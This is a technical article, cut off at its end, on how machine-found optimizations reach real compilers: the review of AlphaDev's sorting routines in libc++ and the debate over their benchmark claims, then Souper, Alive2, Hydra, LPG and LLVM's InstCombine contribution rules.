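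The merged C++ was easier to follow than the assembly code in the paper. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (2023), justine, who writes a C library, converted the published three-element code into working assembly and ran it on (3, 1, 2). It returned (2, 1, 3). In the post, justine explains this by saying that the published code is only the second helper and expects the last two elements to be in order. That can't be the whole reason, because 1 and 2 are already in order. The converted code does sort (3, 2, 1), whose last two elements are in descending order, so a comparison was probably reversed in the conversion. The post also includes a short C translation of the merged C++, which gave justine no such trouble.

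### The review

Gelmi (2022) proposed the routines to LLVM's developers on 24 January in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*. In the description, he disclosed that they came from reinforcement learning and reported that they sorted random integers faster on Intel, ARM and AMD processors. The first version changed one file and applied only to integers.

Nikolas Klauser, a libc++ developer, asked two days later why the patch left out floating-point numbers, since the compiler's output suggested that they would benefit too. He also thought the four-element results were "generally pretty bad". Arthur O'Dwyer had also noticed this but didn't mind losing some speed on tiny lists in exchange for better results on large ones. DeepMind later published good figures for four elements, so either the code or the measurements must have changed.

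Gelmi extended the patch to floating-point numbers and added benchmarks for them. Klauser then suggested including any small type that the processor can copy directly, such as `optional<int>`, an integer that may be absent. Gelmi tested it and found no real gain on Intel, while on ARM, sorting became 2–14% slower for lists of three or more elements. He thought the compiler wasn't generating conditional moves for this type. Without them, the new code does extra copying for no benefit.

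Another problem concerned comparators, the functions `std::sort` uses to determine which of two elements comes first. Programmers can supply their own, and libc++ is meant to avoid copying them unnecessarily. O'Dwyer saw that the new helpers copied them and asked why an existing test hadn't caught it. He suspected that the test never reached the new code, and proposed adding lists of exactly three, four and five elements. He also wanted to give the conditions for using the new code their own name and to limit the code to data stored in one continuous block of memory, and the merged version does both.

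He would have liked to include pointers too. Gelmi resisted because programs often sort pointers with their own comparators, and the team hadn't tested the routines with complicated ones. In the same exchange, O'Dwyer suggested putting the patch on hold until LLVM's developers had finished `ranges::sort`, a newer form of the function that they would soon have to write. He expected that work to take at least a couple of months.

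The patch went ahead anyway, and on 30 March Gelmi restricted the routines to simple comparators and added more tests. A week later Louis Dionne, whom O'Dwyer had called the final arbiter, accepted the patch, calling it a "no-brainer" now that it applied only where LLVM's developers knew it would help. His last requests were about naming and style in the tests. Gelmi didn't think he had permission to commit code to LLVM, so he asked the reviewers to commit the patch. Klauser merged it on 8 April, about eleven weeks after Gelmi had opened it. By then it changed four files, three of which contained tests or benchmarks.

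In the 2023 copy of the file, libc++ uses the new routines only if the elements are integers or floating-point numbers no larger than a pointer, are stored in one contiguous block of memory, and are compared with one of the standard library's own "less than" or "greater than" functions. Strings and pointers don't qualify, and neither do integers that a programmer sorts by their last digit. On a 32-bit processor, 64-bit integers don't qualify either, because they are larger than a pointer. In all these cases libc++ uses the older routines, which are still in the file.

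### What the 70% and the 1.7% measure

DeepMind's headline figures compare libc++ before and after the change. They show an improvement of up to 70% for short lists and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 elements. The full results in the supplement by Mankowitz and colleagues vary with the processor and the type of data. The table shows the change in running time, so a negative number means faster sorting.

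| Processor and type | 4 elements | 5 elements | 16 elements | 262,144 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake, 32-bit integers | −63.9% | −70.9% | −9.1% | −1.0% |
| Intel Skylake, 64-bit integers | −63.6% | −71.0% | −6.0% | −1.3% |
| Intel Skylake, floating point | −69.2% | −71.1% | +2.1% | +1.2% |
| ARMv8, 32-bit integers | −57.5% | −61.0% | −4.6% | −1.7% |
| ARMv8, 64-bit integers | −56.7% | −59.1% | −4.3% | −0.5% |
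| ARMv8, floating point | −61.0% | −59.2% | −3.8% | −1.6% |
| AMD Zen 2, 32-bit integers | −69.9% | −69.7% | −2.7% | no significant change |
| AMD Zen 2, 64-bit integers | −69.9% | −73.7% | −10.8% | −2.8% |
| AMD Zen 2, floating point | −75.4% | −78.6% | −9.7% | −0.8% |

The 70% gain is for a program that sorts only five-element lists. At 16 elements, most of that gain disappears because libc++ spends much of its time in other code. The 1.7% figure matches the ARM result for 32-bit integers, but it is neither the best nor the typical result for the largest lists. Floating-point sorting on Skylake became slightly slower at most sizes from 16 elements up.

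The large gains on short lists are also weak evidence that AlphaDev's new swap move saves time. The instruction counts compare AlphaDev with sorting networks, but the timings compare it with libc++'s old routines, which used branches. A processor predicts which way a branch will go and loses time when the prediction is wrong, which happens often with random data. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the improvement to both the branch-free code and the swap move, but they did not measure the two effects separately.

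The four-element results suggest that most of the speedup came from the branch-free code. That routine is an ordinary network with no swap move and no saved instruction, yet it cut the time by 57–75%. The ARM results also suggest this. On ARM, a conditional select instruction can put its result in a new register, so justine's ARM version of the three-element network needs no temporary copies. The swap move removes one such copy, so it can explain little of the 49–55% saving on three elements there. An engineer who put textbook sorting networks into libc++ would probably have got nearly the same speedup, but according to Mankowitz and colleagues, nobody had changed these routines in over a decade.

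The routines don't speed up every sorting program. On an Intel Core i9, justine's own sort handled 255 megabytes per second with the new routines and 275 with a simple insertion sort for short lists instead. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) tested them inside quicksort, which repeatedly splits a list around a chosen value. On random data, using AlphaDev's networks for three to five elements made almost no difference. Using them for three to eight elements made sorting about 1.25 times as fast on lists of 10,000, with smaller gains on longer lists. On already sorted data, some versions ran about 1.5 times as fast.

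### The dispute over "shortest" and "faster"

Mankowitz and colleagues also claimed to have proved, by checking roughly 10³² programs, that sorting three elements takes at least 17 instructions. Neri (2023) responded in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* with two programs that sort three elements in fewer than 17 instructions.

Neri's first program has 14 instructions and uses a loop. Neri acknowledged that a loop is an obvious way to shorten a program and that the original claim may have covered only branch-free code. Because the loop can repeat instructions, the program executes 10 instructions if the third element is already the largest and 20 if it isn't. On many inputs, it therefore executes more instructions than AlphaDev's program, which has 17.

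His second program, which is harder to dismiss, has 15 instructions and no branches. It compares each pair of elements, combines the three results into a number, and looks that number up in a 24-byte table to find where each element belongs.

The claim is wrong as Mankowitz and colleagues worded it, but a narrower one may still be true. Their game used only a subset of the processor's instructions, and its rules let a program read and write each memory location only once. Neri's loop breaks that rule. His second program relies on a table and on arithmetic instructions that a sorting network doesn't need. If the exhaustive search followed the rules of the game, it showed that 17 instructions is the minimum for programs the game allowed, which is a much weaker result than the paper claims.

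Neri's other objection was about speed. He wrote the three-element network in plain C++ and timed it against AlphaDev's assembly code, subtracting the overhead of the test. AlphaDev's version took between 6% and 29% longer, depending on the compiler and processor, although it has 17 instructions and recent compilers turn Neri's code into 18. Length had predicted speed well in DeepMind's tests, but those tests compared programs produced by one search, and the relation need not hold for code from a compiler. Neri did not claim to have invented the faster version and thought somebody had very likely written it before.

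Neri tested the published assembly code, but libc++ contains a C++ translation that each compiler turns into its own instructions, so his timings don't show that libc++ chose badly. To find out whether it did, somebody would have to put his routine into libc++ and run the library's benchmarks on both routines.

### Maintenance after the merge

On 27 August 2024, Klauser's *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* simplified the code that decides when to use the new routines. It replaced their special list of accepted comparators with a general mechanism already in libc++. It also removed a layer of functions that only chose between the new and old versions, and let the compiler make that choice directly.

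Dionne reverted this change on 20 September because it had made sorting slower and he wanted somebody to investigate. Klauser restored it on 30 October. According to LLVM's commit history, the simplification had slowed sorting for small inputs but fixed an earlier slowdown for larger ones, so he judged it worth having overall. None of this required a new search or retraining, but it did require benchmarks, because a change meant only to tidy the code had altered its speed.

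The conditional-swap network was still there in the LLVM source of 14 January 2025, almost three years after the merge.

### The partitioning change that LLVM withdrew

Another optimization in the same file ran into more problems. It changed partitioning, the step in which quicksort moves smaller elements to the left of a chosen value, the pivot, and larger ones to the right. The new code compares 64 elements with the pivot and records the results as the bits of a single number, a bitset. It does the same at the other end of the list, then uses the two bitsets to swap elements that are on the wrong side. LLVM's description of the change reports up to 50% better performance for numbers and about 10% for other types such as strings.

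This change adapted the known algorithm BlockQuickSort and did not come from AlphaDev's search. The change's author was probably nilayvaish, who prepared for it by reformatting the file in *Format sort.h* (2022). The two projects may have a personal connection, since Mankowitz and colleagues cite a 2021 bitset sort by their co-author Minjae Hwang.

The trouble came from programs with faulty comparators. A C++ comparator must never put an element before itself, but one that uses "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" does. One loop in the new partitioning code moves left through the list until it finds an element that doesn't belong after the pivot. With a valid comparator, the loop stops at the pivot's own position at the latest, so the code doesn't check for the start of the list. But if all the elements are equal and the comparator uses "less than or equal to", every element seems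 to belong after the pivot, including the pivot. The loop then runs past the start of the list and reads memory outside it.

Such programs had always been wrong, but many had worked before. LLVM's developers removed the optimization from version 16, released in March 2023, but kept it in the main branch. On 28 March, Dionne added checks where the code could run out of bounds. They are off by default, and he estimated that 99.9% of users would never turn them on. In June, Danila Kutenin added a more thorough test of comparators for debugging.

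AlphaDev's routines avoided this problem. They access only the three, four or five elements they are given, so they have no loop that could run too far. The reviewers had also limited them to the standard comparators, so they never run with a programmer's own faulty comparator.

### A second result, for hashing

AlphaDev also found a hashing routine that went into Abseil, Google's open-source collection of C++ code, in 2023. Hashing turns a piece of data, such as a user name, into a number that a program can use to find the related record quickly. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, report that the new routine was 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. DeepMind estimated that programs were using it trillions of times a day.

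A hash function is harder to check than a sorting routine because it has no single correct output. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest judging a hash function by its collisions, which occur when different inputs produce the same number. Nobody can try every 16-byte input, so tests can give good evidence but not the proof that was possible for a list of three elements.

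## How does a search result become a merged rewrite rule?

DeepMind could prove its short sorting routines correct by testing every possible order of the elements. A rewrite rule that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, too many to test, so engineers need a logical proof instead. Someone also has to notice code that the compiler could improve, which usually involves particular constants, such as the 2048 in a multiplication. A compiler developer then works out a more general rule and writes it in the compiler's own language. Mukherjee and Regehr (2024), in *Hydra*, describe this as the typical way to add a peephole optimization. Researchers have automated parts of every step, but people still usually write the final code.

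### Finding a missed optimization

Peter Collingbourne, an engineer at Google, wrote the first version of Souper, and John Regehr, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, soon joined him. This version could find only expressions that were always true or always false. In one example from Regehr's *Early Superoptimizer Results*, the code multiplied a 32-bit number by −2 and checked whether the result was 1, and Souper found that it never is.

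Any integer multiplied by −2 is even, so the product can never equal 1. This holds even if the product is too large for 32 bits and wraps around, because wrapping adds or subtracts a multiple of 2³², which is also even. GCC, another widely used open-source compiler, already used this fact, but LLVM did not.

The early findings came from randomly generated C programs. One reader objected that developers would waste time on parts of the language that nobody uses. Regehr replied that random code can expose gaps in optimizations that developers think they already have, but he agreed that real programs should drive most of the work.

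Another reader responded to the results by filing an LLVM bug report. He wanted LLVM to recognize that multiplying by a power of two leaves the lowest binary digits at zero, rather than add a special rule for −2 and 1. The compiler could use that fact in many other places. Regehr also saw each finding as one member of a larger class. He warned that every new optimization makes LLVM slightly bigger and slightly more likely to contain a bug, so developers should weigh those drawbacks against the likely gain.

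### How Souper searches for a replacement

*Souper* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) describes a later version that can also find other constants and short instruction sequences. This version scans LLVM IR for instructions that produce integers. From each one, it works backwards through the instructions that supply the inputs and collects them into an expression, stopping at anything it can't analyze, such as a number loaded from memory or a floating-point instruction.

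Souper also records conditions implied by the surrounding branches. For example, x can't be negative in the `else` part of `if (x < 0)`, so the compiler may replace x / 16 with a right shift by four bits. Division and the shift can give different results for negative numbers.

Souper then uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. The theory here is arithmetic on binary numbers with a fixed number of digits. To compare an expression f with a possible replacement g, Souper gives the solver the formula f(x) ≠ g(x). Any solution is an input on which the two differ. If the solver proves there is no solution, f and g are equivalent.

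Finding a replacement is harder than checking one, because Souper needs a single g that works for every input:

$$\exists g\;\forall x:\quad g(x)=f(x)$$

Souper also looks for the such g with the lowest cost. It could check every possible replacement in order of cost, but Sasnauskas and colleagues found this too slow when the answer contained an unusual constant or more than a few instructions. They used counterexample-guided inductive synthesis instead. The solver first looks for an arrangement of instructions and constants that gives the right result for at least one input. A separate query then looks for a counterexample, an input on which that arrangement fails. If there is one, Souper rules out the arrangement and tries again.

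Suppose the original code shifts a 32-bit number x right by three places and then left by three. Souper begins with replacements that need no new instructions. It might try x itself, which is correct for x = 8 but fails for x = 9, where the original code gives 8. The constant 8 is correct for both inputs but fails for x = 16. After ruling out all such replacements, Souper allows one new instruction and can find x AND 4294967288. In binary, that constant is 29 ones followed by three zeros, so the AND clears the last three bits of x, as the two shifts do. The solver finds no counterexample, and the new code is one instruction shorter.

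When Regehr ran Souper on about 30,000 expressions from SPEC programs in 2015, its search could use only one copy of each kind of instruction, so it couldn't find a replacement that needed two XORs. More copies would have slowed the search. Later versions went back to listing candidates. According to *PrediPrune* (2025), which uses machine learning to reduce the number of solver checks, Souper may generate from a few to several hundred candidates for one expression.

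Compiler developers may not want a replacement even if it is correct and apparently more efficient. In the 2015 results, Souper often replaced a two-instruction test of a number's lowest bit with one instruction that cuts off all the other bits. LLVM's convention is to use the two-instruction form. Regehr thought the change would be an easy improvement to LLVM, but Sasnauskas and colleagues later reported that LLVM's optimizer would change the new code straight back. Compilers choose one standard form for equivalent code so that other rules have fewer patterns to recognize. LLVM's developers had never written down all of these preferences, so Souper's estimate of which code was better could not include them.

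### Language models as the search tool

A language model can suggest a replacement without working through a list of candidates, but its suggestion may be wrong. *LPO* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a model to propose more efficient versions of LLVM code and formal verification to filter out the incorrect ones.

LPO found 62 missed peephole optimizations. LLVM's developers confirmed 28 of them and had already fixed another 13. The other 21 may include rejections, duplicates and unanswered reports, so these figures don't give a rejection rate. Confirmation also doesn't mean that a rule was merged, since a developer can agree that LLVM misses an optimization without thinking it worth adding.

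The dissertation *Peephole Optimizations* describes Iago, a replacement for Souper that combines a language model with formal verification. The model's answers are often almost right, so Iago keeps an answer's overall structure and searches for changes that make it correct. This lets it find optimizations with two or more instructions in the replacement, which are hard to find with Souper's enumeration.

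### Proving that a rule is legal

Souper has its own equivalence checker, but LLVM's developers commonly use Alive2, and many reports of missed optimizations in LLVM's issue tracker link to an Alive2 check. It turns the legality check described earlier into a search for an input on which the rewrite goes wrong. In simplified form, the solver looks for an x that satisfies:

$$D_{\text{old}}(x)\;\wedge\;\bigl(\neg D_{\text{new}}(x)\;\vee\;\text{new}(x)\neq\text{old}(x)\bigr)$$

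Here D(x) means that the code has a defined result for x. A solution is an input for which the old code has a defined result and the new code has a different result or no defined result. If no solution exists, the new code refines the old code, so the rewrite is legal.

Refinement works in one direction only. An 8-bit signed number can be at most 127, and adding 1 to 127 normally wraps around to −128. Suppose code tests whether x + 1 is greater than x for such a number. The compiler can't replace this test with "true", because the test is false when x is 127. However, LLVM IR has a flag, `nsw`, that makes the result of an addition undefined if it overflows. With this flag on the addition, the test has no defined result when x is 127 and is true for every other input, so the compiler can replace it with "true". But the compiler can't add `nsw` to an ordinary addition, because that would make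 a defined result undefined.

Undefined results also cause trouble in rules that look like simple arithmetic. A left shift by C₁ places followed by another by C₂ places can be replaced with a single shift by C₁ + C₂ only if that sum is less than the number's width in bits. Shifting a 32-bit number by 20 places twice gives 0, because every bit has moved off the end, but LLVM does not define the result of a single shift by 40 places. Mukherjee and Regehr's version of the rule therefore includes this limit as a precondition. A developer who tested the rule only with small shifts would not notice the problem.

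A legal rewrite can still break a program that already contains undefined behaviour, much as libc++'s new partitioning code broke programs with faulty comparators. Sasnauskas and colleagues found that several SPEC programs misbehaved after Souper optimized them, unless the researchers stopped Souper from exploiting undefined behaviour.

Alive2's proofs also have limits. It is a bounded checker, so it examines only a limited number of loop iterations, but this rarely matters for peephole rules, which have no loops. Integer width matters much more. LLVM allows integers of almost any width, but Alive2 checks one width at a time, and a rule proved at one width can be wrong at another. For example, replacing x × y with x AND y is correct for one-bit integers but wrong for wider ones.

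Hydra and LPG deal with this by checking a rule at every width up to 64 bits. That is strong evidence for a rule that should work at any width, but it doesn't prove the rule correct for 128-bit integers, which some programs use. Rules that convert between widths are slower to check because there are many combinations of widths. For these rules, Hydra can limit the check to widths that are powers of two and add that restriction to the rule's precondition.

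The solver sometimes runs out of time, especially on multiplication, division and floating-point arithmetic. It can also be wrong. Sasnauskas and colleagues traced one misbehaving program to an incorrect answer from Z3, which Alive2 also uses. Z3's developers quickly fixed the bug.

### Turning one example into a general rule

A replacement can be proven correct and still be too specific to be useful. The earlier example replaces ((x XOR 173) AND 94) XOR 57 with (x AND 94) XOR 53. The compiler could use it only on code with those exact constants, which few programs would contain.

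To generalize it, call the constants 173, 94 and 57 C₁, C₂ and C₃, and find a formula that gives the new constant, C₄, from those three. In the equation below, ⊕ means XOR, which gives 1 where two binary digits differ, and & means AND, which gives 1 only where both digits are 1. The example was correct because AND distributes over XOR, and that holds for any constants. Where a digit of C₂ is 0, the AND makes everything 0. Where it is 1, the AND changes nothing. It therefore makes no difference whether the compiler applies C₂ before or after the XOR:

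$$((x\oplus C_1)\,\&\,C_2)\oplus C_3=(x\,\&\,C_2)\oplus\underbrace{(C_1\,\&\,C_2)\oplus C_3}_{C_4}$$

So C₄ = (C₁ AND C₂) XOR C₃. With x = 5, both sides give 49:

| Original code | Binary | Decimal | Replacement | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 XOR 173 | 10101000 | 168 | 5 AND 94 | 00000100 | 4 |
| 168 AND 94 | 00001000 | 8 | 4 XOR 53 | 00110001 | 49 |
| 8 XOR 57 | 00110001 | 49 | | | |

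This one rule covers all 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) choices of three 8-bit constants, as well as wider numbers.

Testing one value of x can catch a mistake but can't prove the rule. A wrong formula can also easily fit the original example. For instance, C₂ − (C₁ AND C₃) gives 94 − 41, which is also 53. But if C₁ is 0 and the other constants stay the same, this formula gives 94 instead of 57, so for x = 0 the original code returns 57 and the replacement returns 94. An automatic tool will produce many formulas that fit by coincidence, so it has to check each one it proposes.

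### Hydra

Hydra generalizes an optimization in small steps and uses Alive2 to check the results. Mukherjee and Regehr demonstrate the process on a multiplication by 2048:

| Step | Rule | Legal? |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a 64-bit example | If y ≠ 0, replace (y − 42) × 2048 with (y − 42) << 11 | Yes |
| Remove irrelevant parts | Replace z × 2048 with z << 11 | Yes |
| Shrink to 4-bit numbers | Replace z × 2 with z << 1 | Yes |
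| Replace constants with symbols | Replace z × C with z << D | No |
| Find a formula for D | Replace z × C with z << log₂(C) | No |
| Find a precondition | Make the same replacement if C is a power of two | Yes |
| Check other widths | Keep the same rule for numbers of any width | Yes |

Superoptimizers often include irrelevant details, such as the subtraction of 42 and the condition that y isn't zero. Removing them makes the rule apply more widely. Using fewer bits also helps because the solver works much faster on 4-bit numbers. In one case, reducing a rule from 64 bits to eight made the solver about 50 times faster.

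To find formulas for constants, Hydra first works backwards from the known example. For the XOR rule, it could take the target 53, solve 57 XOR r = 53 to get r = 12, and then find that 173 AND 94 is 12, which completes the formula. This method succeeds about 70% of the time. When it fails, Hydra tries combinations of the available constants and operations, sometimes using part of the original expression as a template. It looks for preconditions in a similar way. It discards any that exclude the original example or allow inputs on which the rule is known to fail, then checks the rest with the solver.

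Generalizing optimizations made them apply far more often. Mukherjee and Regehr used Souper to collect 26,162 specific optimizations from SPEC programs with InstCombine switched off. Hydra generalized 77% of them at least partly, in about seven hours. Mukherjee and Regehr then removed duplicates, rules that LLVM couldn't express and rules that others already covered, which left 196. The ten most-used specific optimizations applied 18,695 times across the benchmarks, while the ten most-used general rules applied 442,860 times, almost 24 times as often.

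Mukherjee and Regehr also tested Hydra on LLVM's issue tracker. They found 98 reports of missed optimizations for InstCombine and selected 40 that were within Hydra's scope. Hydra fully generalized 30 of these, so the 75% success rate applies only to integer optimizations that the researchers judged suitable. Of the ten failures, four needed formulas or preconditions that Hydra could not find, three were rules that it could not prove for different widths, and three timed out.

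### LPG

LPG uses a language model in two stages. In the first, the model replaces constants with symbols and proposes the preconditions they need. In the second, it looks for expressions it can replace with a single value and preconditions it can relax. LPG checks each proposal with Alive2. It also compiles the code for x86-64, uses a simulator to count the small internal operations the processor would perform, and accepts only rules that reduce this count. If a check fails during the first stage, the model receives the error or counterexample and tries again.

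The cases LPG solved include one that an LLVM maintainer had said he didn't know how to generalize. The code negates V, a value between 0 and 63, as a 64-bit number. It then shifts the result right by eight bits and combines the shifted and unshifted numbers with OR, which gives 1 wherever either bit is 1. If V is 0, the answer is 0. Otherwise −V begins with at least 58 ones, and the shifted copy fills in the remaining bits, so the answer is 64 ones. The compiler can therefore replace these operations with a check of whether V is zero.

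LPG's first general rule allowed shifts between 6 and 32 places. LPG later raised the upper limit to 58, the largest shift that works. With a shift of 59 places and V = 33, for example, one digit of the answer would wrongly be 0. Liao and colleagues posted the finished rule in LLVM's issue tracker, where the maintainer acknowledged that it was correct and general. But the issue was still unresolved when they wrote their paper.

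LPG can also handle floating-point numbers. For example, a compiler can replace a test of whether 2x − 1 equals 0 with a test of whether x equals 0.5. The general version replaces "2x + C equals 0" with "x equals −C/2". It needs two preconditions that always hold in ordinary algebra. Halving −C and doubling the result must give −C, because a very small number can lose digits when halved. C × 0 must also equal 0, which rules out infinity and the special value "not a number".

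Overall, LPG generalized 90 of 102 optimizations from LLVM's issue tracker:

| Test cases | Number | LPG succeeded | Hydra succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra's original integer cases | 40 | 36 | 23 |
| Newer integer cases | 41 | 38 | 12 |
| Floating-point cases | 16 | 12 | Not supported |
| Memory cases | 5 | 4 | Not supported |

LPG solved every case that Hydra solved. Among those 35 cases, its rule was strictly more general in 22 and Hydra's in two.

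The comparison with Hydra needs some caution because LPG's developers ran both tools. In their test, Hydra solved only 23 of its own 40 cases, although Mukherjee and Regehr had reported 30. The reason isn't clear, but the two teams may have used different versions of Hydra or different success criteria. Even with 30 successes, Hydra would have trailed LPG on those 40 cases, and the gap was much wider on the newer ones.

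The newer cases also make it less likely that the language model had already seen the solutions. Liao and colleagues took them from issues reported after May 2025, and the training data for their main model, Gemini 3 Pro, ended in January 2025. The choice of model made a large difference. Of the 62 newer cases, the largest Qwen3 model they tried solved 53 when it reasoned before answering and 33 when it didn't. A smaller one solved 37 with reasoning and 28 without.

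LPG's proofs also vary in strength. When Alive2 runs out of time, LPG repeatedly halves the width of the numbers until it gets an answer. A rule that passes only with narrow numbers could still fail with wider ones, so a reviewer would need to know which widths LPG had checked. A success in these tests means that LPG produced a verified rule that reduced the simulator's count, not that LLVM's developers merged it.

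### Writing the rule in C++

Written for InstCombine, the XOR rule might look like this:

```cpp
Value *X;
const APInt *C1, *C2, *C3;

if (match(&I, m_Xor(m_OneUse(m_And(m_Xor(m_Value(X), m_APInt(C1)),
                                   m_APInt(C2))),
                    m_APInt(C3)))) {
  APInt C4 = (*C1 & *C2) ^ *C3;
  return BinaryOperator::CreateXor(Builder.CreateAnd(X, *C2),
                                   ConstantInt::get(I.getType(), C4));
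}
```

The `match` call checks whether an instruction fits the pattern and records the value of x and the three constants. The next line calculates C₄, and the last statement creates the replacement.

The search result did not include the `m_OneUse` condition, which requires that nothing else in the program uses the result of the AND. If something did, the compiler would have to keep the old AND and the XOR before it, and the new code would have four instructions where the old code had three. Souper analyzes each expression separately and doesn't account for these other uses, so a developer has to add the condition.

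Hydra can generate this kind of C++ automatically, although about a quarter of the rules it derived from Souper's output had preconditions that LLVM cannot check. Mukherjee and Regehr replaced InstCombine with the 196 general rules in an experimental version of LLVM 17. The compiled SPEC programs gave correct answers and were broadly similar in size and speed to those built with InstCombine. One video encoder was much slower, mainly because InstCombine has a special rule for calls to the `abs` function, which Hydra doesn't handle. The generated code also made the compiler about 4% slower than standard LLVM, whose engineers have spent years making their hand-written rules fast, partly by sharing work between similar patterns.

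An Alive2 proof covers the rule but not the C++ that a developer writes to apply it. A developer could verify the right rule and then swap two constants in the code. Some other compilers reduce this risk with a special language for writing rules. RPython's *JIT Integer Optimization Peephole Rule DSL* describes one for PyPy, a fast version of Python. PyPy's build process proves the rules correct with Z3 and generates the code from them. Mukherjee and Regehr compared LLVM with GCC, Go and Cranelift, and concluded that LLVM had the best tool for verifying peephole rules but the worst language for writing them.

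Researchers have also begun to test whether coding agents can do this last step, as in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026). LLVM's reviewers still have to approve each rule, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

### Which compiler changes came from Souper

Sasnauskas and colleagues sent LLVM's developers ranked lists of Souper's findings in November 2014 and July 2015. They put optimizations that would apply often near the top and tried to leave out any that LLVM could already perform. One developer replied that he had fixed the worst cases of one problem. Another, writing from memory, listed seven commits that resulted directly or indirectly from using Souper. The researchers saw other commits that mentioned Souper, but they had no good way to measure its total effect on LLVM.

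The clearest published count for LLVM is seven commits linked to Souper, some only indirectly. That is few compared with the more than 5,000 commits that InstCombine received between 2010 and the Hydra study. Souper may also have influenced changes that don't mention it. Many of Souper's most common findings disappeared from later results as LLVM improved, but developers could have made some of those improvements without it.

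This process is better documented for Microsoft's Visual C++ compiler. Sasnauskas and colleagues, including Gratian Lup at Microsoft, collected 15,846 different expressions from the Windows kernel. Souper found a more efficient version of 935 of them, each within a minute. The compiler could already perform many of these optimizations, so the team chose 40 of the remaining ones that would apply often. They generalized each one by hand, checked it with Alive (the predecessor of Alive2), and wrote the code themselves.

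Supporting these rules also required adding two new analyses to the compiler. One tries to prove that certain bits of a value are always zero or always one. The other finds bits that don't affect the rest of the program. Adding these analyses took more work than copying 40 replacements into a list, but they also let the compiler optimize many related expressions.

The new optimizations made the Windows kernel about 0.1% smaller. A full build of Windows 10 shrank by about 300 KB, or 0.02%. Some files became larger, mostly because the optimizations made more functions small enough for the compiler to inline. The savings are modest for the work involved, but they apply to every copy of Windows built with the new compiler.

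In both compilers, people wrote the final code by hand. Souper could also run as a pass inside LLVM and apply its findings automatically. In this mode it made the clang program 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower, for reasons that Sasnauskas and colleagues couldn't explain. The first compilation of a program often took 5 to 25 times as long because the solver had to run. Later compilations were much faster because Souper saved the solver's results.

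Google reportedly archived Souper's repository on 30 October 2025, making it read-only. The project's page, Google's *souper*, had described it as unofficial. Archiving mainly affects the search for new rules, since the optimizations already in LLVM and Visual C++ are fixed artifacts. To keep Souper working with new versions of LLVM, someone would have to copy the project and maintain it separately. Hydra, which uses Souper's code and its representation of expressions, would need the same maintenance.

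## When do maintainers turn a fixed artifact away?

LLVM's developers may refuse a rewrite rule even if it is readable and proven correct. Each rule in InstCombine makes the compiler a little slower and harder to maintain, so a contributor also has to show that the rule is worth adding. During 2025, LLVM's reviewers also faced a growing number of poor contributions from people using language models, and in January 2026 the project adopted a policy to protect reviewers' time.

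### What a contributor has to supply

In March 2024, LLVM maintainer Nikita Popov's written rules for the InstCombine pass were under review in *Add contributor guide* (2024). The finished version, LLVM's *InstCombine contributor guide*, says in its opening lines that people who follow it will get much faster approval.

Every pull request should have at least one Alive2 proof in its description, with general values instead of particular constants wherever possible. For example, a contributor might want to replace the signed test X / C < X with X > 0. A proof for C = 123 succeeds, but the rule fails when C is 1, because X / 1 is never less than X. The proof fails if C is a general value, so the contributor has to add the precondition C ≠ 1. If Alive2 keeps timing out, contributors should submit the proof anyway, so an incomplete proof doesn't automatically disqualify a rule.

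Somebody also has to check that the proof covers the right cases. In the copy of the guide that AMD hosts, the sample precondition for "x is a power of two" counts the 1s in x's binary form but then tests whether x, rather than the count, equals 1. A contributor who pasted it into a proof would prove the rule only for x = 1.

The guide is equally specific about tests. Contributors first commit tests that record what the compiler does without the new rule, then add the rule in a second commit, so the reviewer sees which outputs it changes. They should include negative tests that each break only one precondition. They also need tests in which something else in the program uses an intermediate result. For the XOR rule in the previous section, such a test would confirm that the compiler leaves the code alone when another instruction uses the result of the AND.

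A rule can pass all of this and still be rejected because it isn't useful. According to the guide, rules with no use in real programs "provide negative value" because they take up reviewers' time, complicate the code and slow down compilation. Usefulness is usually obvious, so most contributors don't have to prove it, but reviewers may ask about it if a rule is complex or unusual. They will probably reject a fix for a missed optimization found by a fuzzer, a tool that generates random programs, unless there is evidence that the pattern occurs in real code. One of Regehr's readers raised much the same objection to Souper's early findings. *MetaphIR* (2026) presents a tool for analysing how widely a rule applies across a large collection of code, which could provide such evidence.

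### Why a correct rule can be a bad one

InstCombine visits each instruction in a program and calls the code for that kind of instruction, as *MetaphIR* describes. The XOR rule would therefore add a check on XOR instructions in every program compiled with optimization, even those where its pattern never occurs.

Even checks that take almost no time add up. Red Hat's *How single iteration InstCombine improves LLVM compile time* (2023) explains that LLVM spreads its work over hundreds of analyses and passes, so compile time usually rises or falls through many small changes of about 0.1% each. A rare exception it describes, a change to InstCombine, cut total compile time by about 4%, a gain that would be canceled by forty changes that each added 0.1%.

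A new rule can also conflict with the standard forms that other rules rely on. InstCombine rewrites the unsigned test x ≤ 7 as x < 8 only for consistency, since neither form is faster. If a standard form is slow on some processor, a contributor can't switch the rule off for that processor and has to add the reverse rule to that processor's back end. LLVM's *Update InstCombine contributor guide*, a later change to the guide, lists ten of these standard forms. For example, signed division becomes unsigned division when neither number is negative. The change was meant to reduce wrong code and slowdowns, and it documented some of the conventions that Souper's cost estimates had missed.

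Two rules that undo each other can hang the compiler. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* describes a rule that a coding agent wrote for adding two offsets to a memory address y. The rule changed (y + a) + 8148 into y + (a + 8148) so that the compiler could combine the offsets, but it didn't check whether anything else used the intermediate address, y + a. When something did, an existing rule changed the code back, and the two rules kept reversing each other forever. LLVM 22 limits how many times InstCombine goes through a whole function, but not how long it can keep processing new instructions within one round.

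If a rule is too narrow, a small change to the source code can make the optimization disappear, but if it is too broad, LLVM's developers have to maintain code for cases that never arise. The guide recommends looking for a rule that works with any constant and covering close relatives, such as "not equal" alongside "equal", though it describes the right scope as quite subjective.

### Rules that stay in the issue tracker

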